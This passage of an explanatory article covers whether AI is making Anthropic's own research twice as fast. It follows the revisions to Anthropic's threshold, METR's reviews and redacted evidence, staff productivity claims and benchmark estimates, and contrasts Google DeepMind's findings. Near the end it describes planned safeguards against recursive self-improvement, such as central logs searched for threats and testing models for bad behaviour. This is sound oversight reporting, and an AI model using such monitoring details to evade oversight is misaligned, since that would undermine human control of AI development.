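- The rate must be double what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and also double the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than extra staff or computing power.
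- Continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

A footnote explains what doubling means. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much computing power as the year before and its algorithms become three times as efficient, which together amount to a ninefold increase in scale. At double the rate, the developer makes two years' progress in one, so the increase is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

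### How the wording changed

Anthropic added a threshold for AI research in October 2024. In March 2025 it split the threshold into two levels, one for a model that could fully automate entry-level research work and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research. The current policy has no separate level for entry-level work.

The rewritten policy of February 2026 described the doubling as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could refer to AI progress or to researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) said in April that it had always meant AI progress, and reworded the threshold.

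In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI does not meet the threshold if it only offsets a slowdown in progress, because the two effects might go on cancelling out. Suppose progress would have slowed to half its usual pace this year, but AI tools brought it back to normal. AI would have doubled the pace compared with what would have happened without it, but progress would be no faster than usual. Anthropic explains in the policy's changelog that the threshold is meant to capture the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement" (AI helping to build better AI, which helps to build still better AI) and "has proven difficult to operationalize".

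These revisions fix ambiguities, and Anthropic published its reasons for them. But "Anthropic's threshold" meant different things in February, April and July, so a statement that a model had not crossed it is only as clear as the version in force at the time.

### The February case and METR's review

On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, which still applied at the time. It conceded that ruling out that the model had reached the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. In its risk report that month, it argued that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research in any field was very low. The evidence included internal tests of AI research, monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a survey of how staff used the model. According to METR's *Updated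 Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, much of this evidence was not public.

METR, which saw some of the unpublished material, judged in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its sample size, the granularity of its questions and its framing.

A small sample leaves a lot of room for error. If none of the 15 employees surveyed thought a model could do a junior researcher's job, the 95% Wilson interval would still allow for about 20% of all staff thinking it could. A yes-or-no question about replacing a researcher also lacks granularity, because someone who thinks the model can do a tenth of the job and someone who thinks it can do nine-tenths would both answer "no". Framing can also matter, since people asked whether a model could replace a colleague may think of its mistakes,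 while people asked how they would manage without it may think of its successes.

METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. One answer rarely changes a survey's result, but the error made the evidence look slightly more reassuring than it was.

METR's more serious objection was to the argument itself, because it thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. A team of ten with good AI tools might do the work of twenty even if the tools could not replace any member of the team, so asking staff whether a model can replace people would not reveal the speedup.

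METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 suggested this and nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's report to rely on. It recommended running larger surveys with more finely graded answers and reporting evidence that would show acceleration earlier.

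### What staff say about their own speed

METR had particular reason to distrust self-reports. In its 2025 trial, the open-source developers took about 20% longer with AI tools than without them (METR, 2026), but afterwards they believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

Many developers avoided the follow-up trial because they did not want to work without AI. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR as saying that the trial gave "only very weak evidence" of how much more the newer tools help. Anthropic's threshold has a similar problem, because it requires a comparison with progress "in the absence of significant AI contributions", and such progress becomes harder to observe as everyone adopts the tools.

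Employees at Anthropic report much larger gains. *wunan's shortform* quotes a post about one of the company's system cards, in which heavy users reported a median gain of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. The difference suggests that a few people gave very high answers. wunan does not believe the figures and cites METR's trial as a reason. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that by October, staff using the company's best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was twice the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These answers came from informal polls on Slack.

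Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* shows how strong claims of large productivity gains are if taken literally. A fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic would do just as well without AI if its technical staff did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The post's author thinks a gain that large is very unlikely.

Counting lines of code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each contributed eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as before, but warns that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, used several standard economic models to estimate how much the eightfold increase would raise a researcher's total output. All of them gave a gain of more than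 twofold, but Kwa assumed that each line was as useful as one written before 2025, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, with code weighted at one-third. In a common economic model, producing eight times as much code with everything else unchanged doubles research output (8^(1/3) = 2). If each line is worth only half as much as before, the effective increase in code is fourfold, and research output rises only 1.6 times. Even a true doubling of research output would not meet the threshold, since researchers with twice as many ideas may have to wait for the computing power to test them.

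### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its research in more depth later in the year. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work from 12 August to 29 October. METR held about 15 interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free, mostly to analyse data. thezvi lists test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and staff numbers, and figures on how efficient the company's algorithms had become among the material METR saw. Anthropic excluded some particularly sensitive topics from the interviews.

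METR published its findings on 5 November. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times.

The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and found that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

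That interval covers only one way of doing the analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR suggests this figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models are too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own estimate, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5, was 1.7, and that METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

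METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that other explanations, such as a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough, could have started the acceleration in late 2025 but could not explain why it had lasted. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped them with their research and did little of it independently. METR treated the Slack polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

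The available measures give very different answers:

| Measure | Reported increase | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Staff's opinion of their own productivity | About 12 times | Errors of self-assessment; delays elsewhere in the company |
| Code per engineer | 8 times | Quality of the code; all other work |
| Research output inferred from code | More than 2 times | Changes in the quality of code |
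| Growth in benchmark scores | 1.9 times | Abilities that are hard to score |

The threshold concerns the pace of progress, which only benchmark growth measures, and benchmark growth gives the smallest figure. METR notes, however, that AECI covers tasks that are easy to check, where models may be improving faster than elsewhere, and that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. A one-point gain near the top of the index may also represent a different amount of progress than a one-point gain lower down.

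METR's staff do not seem to have expected substantial acceleration, which surprised thezvi. It is therefore less likely that they got this result by reading their expectations into ambiguous data.

### What readers could not see

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's full report, which was about 100 pages long. METR states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could say when information had been removed and whether a conclusion depended on it. Readers of the public version can see the conclusion and an index that partly supports it, but they have to trust METR about the rest of the evidence.

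Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would show other developers how to go faster. This concern is reasonable if the acceleration is dangerous, but it is also convenient, since Anthropic would want to keep the same information from competitors even if there were no danger.

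Outside access to Anthropic's private August risk report added detail to the public version. Publicly, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains, according to Benzinga (2026). *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public report with what METR disclosed about the private one. In private, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

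METR calculated from the figures in the private report that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement accurately reported Anthropic's best estimate but did not show how close that estimate was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

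Anthropic's policy also provides for some scrutiny inside the company by requiring that at least 200 employees receive the risk reports without redactions. Until July, it required Anthropic to share them with all staff who had ordinary clearance.

### Has Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR and said colleagues did the assessment, wrote after its publication that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold seemed to have been crossed. Three of METR's conclusions support this reading. METR's best estimate is a doubling, it attributes most of the acceleration to AI, and it saw no major bottleneck that would stop further acceleration in the next 12 months (although its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work).

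In a filing on 2 November, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, citing its overall pace of progress and its expectations for future models, not its observations of current ones. Cotra agrees that Anthropic has met the threshold, but bases that conclusion on the acceleration METR measured.

METR's measurements alone would not show whether the pace has crossed the threshold of 2. Their 95% interval is 1.5 to 2.8, so the data are compatible with a pace clearly below the threshold and with one well above it.

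The result also depends on the baseline. METR compared the current pace with Anthropic's pace from March 2024 to October 2025, but the policy's baseline is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. Suppose the earlier pace was 1, the current pace is 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would then have risen to 1.2, and the current pace is 1.67 times that, short of the required doubling. If the current pace is 3, the top of METR's range, the pace without AI would be 1.4, and the current pace is 2.1 times that. On this stricter reading, METR's central estimates put Anthropic below the threshold, though the 80% is a guess and the range is wide.

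The policy's other baseline is the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow, as METR thinks possible, an earlier period might set a higher standard. For example, progress at 1.25 times METR's baseline over three generations would raise the requirement from 2 to 2.5 times that baseline. In August Anthropic was fairly confident that the speed-up in 2025 came mainly from factors other than AI, but it believed AI had helped to sustain the faster pace since then. That makes it hard to say which months belong in the baseline.

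The policy defines "dramatic" acceleration as a doubling that seems likely to lead to more, so the word itself should make no difference. In practice it encourages people to look for a visible break, even though an acceleration of 1.9 times is hardly less dramatic than one of 2.1 times. The condition that further acceleration seems likely does more to distinguish a temporary burst from the recursive self-improvement that Anthropic is worried about. METR's evidence on this condition is mainly that it has not found an obstacle to further acceleration, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible obstacles.

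Deciding on the basis of expectations can let a company recognise an acceleration early. Benchmarks measure progress only after a model exists, when the research behind the acceleration is already finished. Anthropic had acknowledged in its filings that it noticed a past acceleration only after it had happened. However, outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Anthropic does not say in the filing which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects, and METR lists the company's forecasts for future models among the redacted material.

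### What meeting the threshold requires

Under the policy, Anthropic plans at this level to run ambitious research projects on security, keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for threats, and test its models systematically for bad behaviour. It also plans to become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them. The policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, such as protection against the most capable states, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

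One of the firmer commitments requires Anthropic to obtain a full external review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a "highly capable" model, which the policy defines as one that crosses this threshold. This requirement may not apply yet. Anthropic has decided that its overall progress meets the threshold but says that Mythos 5.2 does not. If the policy is read literally, the company could be over the threshold without having a model that triggers the review.

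thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had predicted that if a leading developer's model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the event. The timing of the July revision gives the suspicion some support, since Anthropic narrowed the definition a week before the date on which METR thinks its models may have crossed it. But Anthropic then announced a crossing that the measured evidence did not force it to announce, which is the opposite of what thezvi predicted. It had other reasons to be open, because a company selling shares can face lawsuits if it hides a serious risk, and investors may like to hear that its research is accelerating.

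Anthropic has since activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that the company postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and will wait 14 days before using a new advanced model to develop later ones. Dario Amodei had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. If progress is now twice as fast, a six-week delay holds back about as much progress as a 12-week delay would have before.

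### Google DeepMind's steady line

Google DeepMind reached nearly the opposite conclusion in October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One recent model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. About 88% of changes to its code still needed a person to steer or contribute.

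Claude writes a large majority of the code that Anthropic adds to its products, and AI writes a similar share at Google. If that share were a good indicator of acceleration, Google should have sped up too. Both companies count a change as AI-written when AI writes it under a person's direction, regardless of how much time this saves.

Both companies also track capability over time, but they use different indexes and starting dates, and probably different rules about unreleased models. Adding a few internal models raised Anthropic's estimate from 1.7 to 1.9, and adding other developers' models lowered it to 1.4, so such choices could explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI's figures are even harder to compare because they measure how often agents finish the tasks researchers give them and are weak evidence of the pace of progress.

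Google's steady trend could also hide a large contribution from AI if progress would otherwise have slowed. Anthropic excluded this case from its threshold in July. Such a contribution would help explain why Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). But an executive's interview comment is weaker evidence than a measured trend, and the situation may have changed between the two statements.

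Anthropic's researchers may really be getting more out of AI than Google's are. To find out, someone would have to score both companies' models, including the unreleased ones, on the same tests and from the same starting date. METR has had the necessary access at Anthropic and would need similar access at Google.
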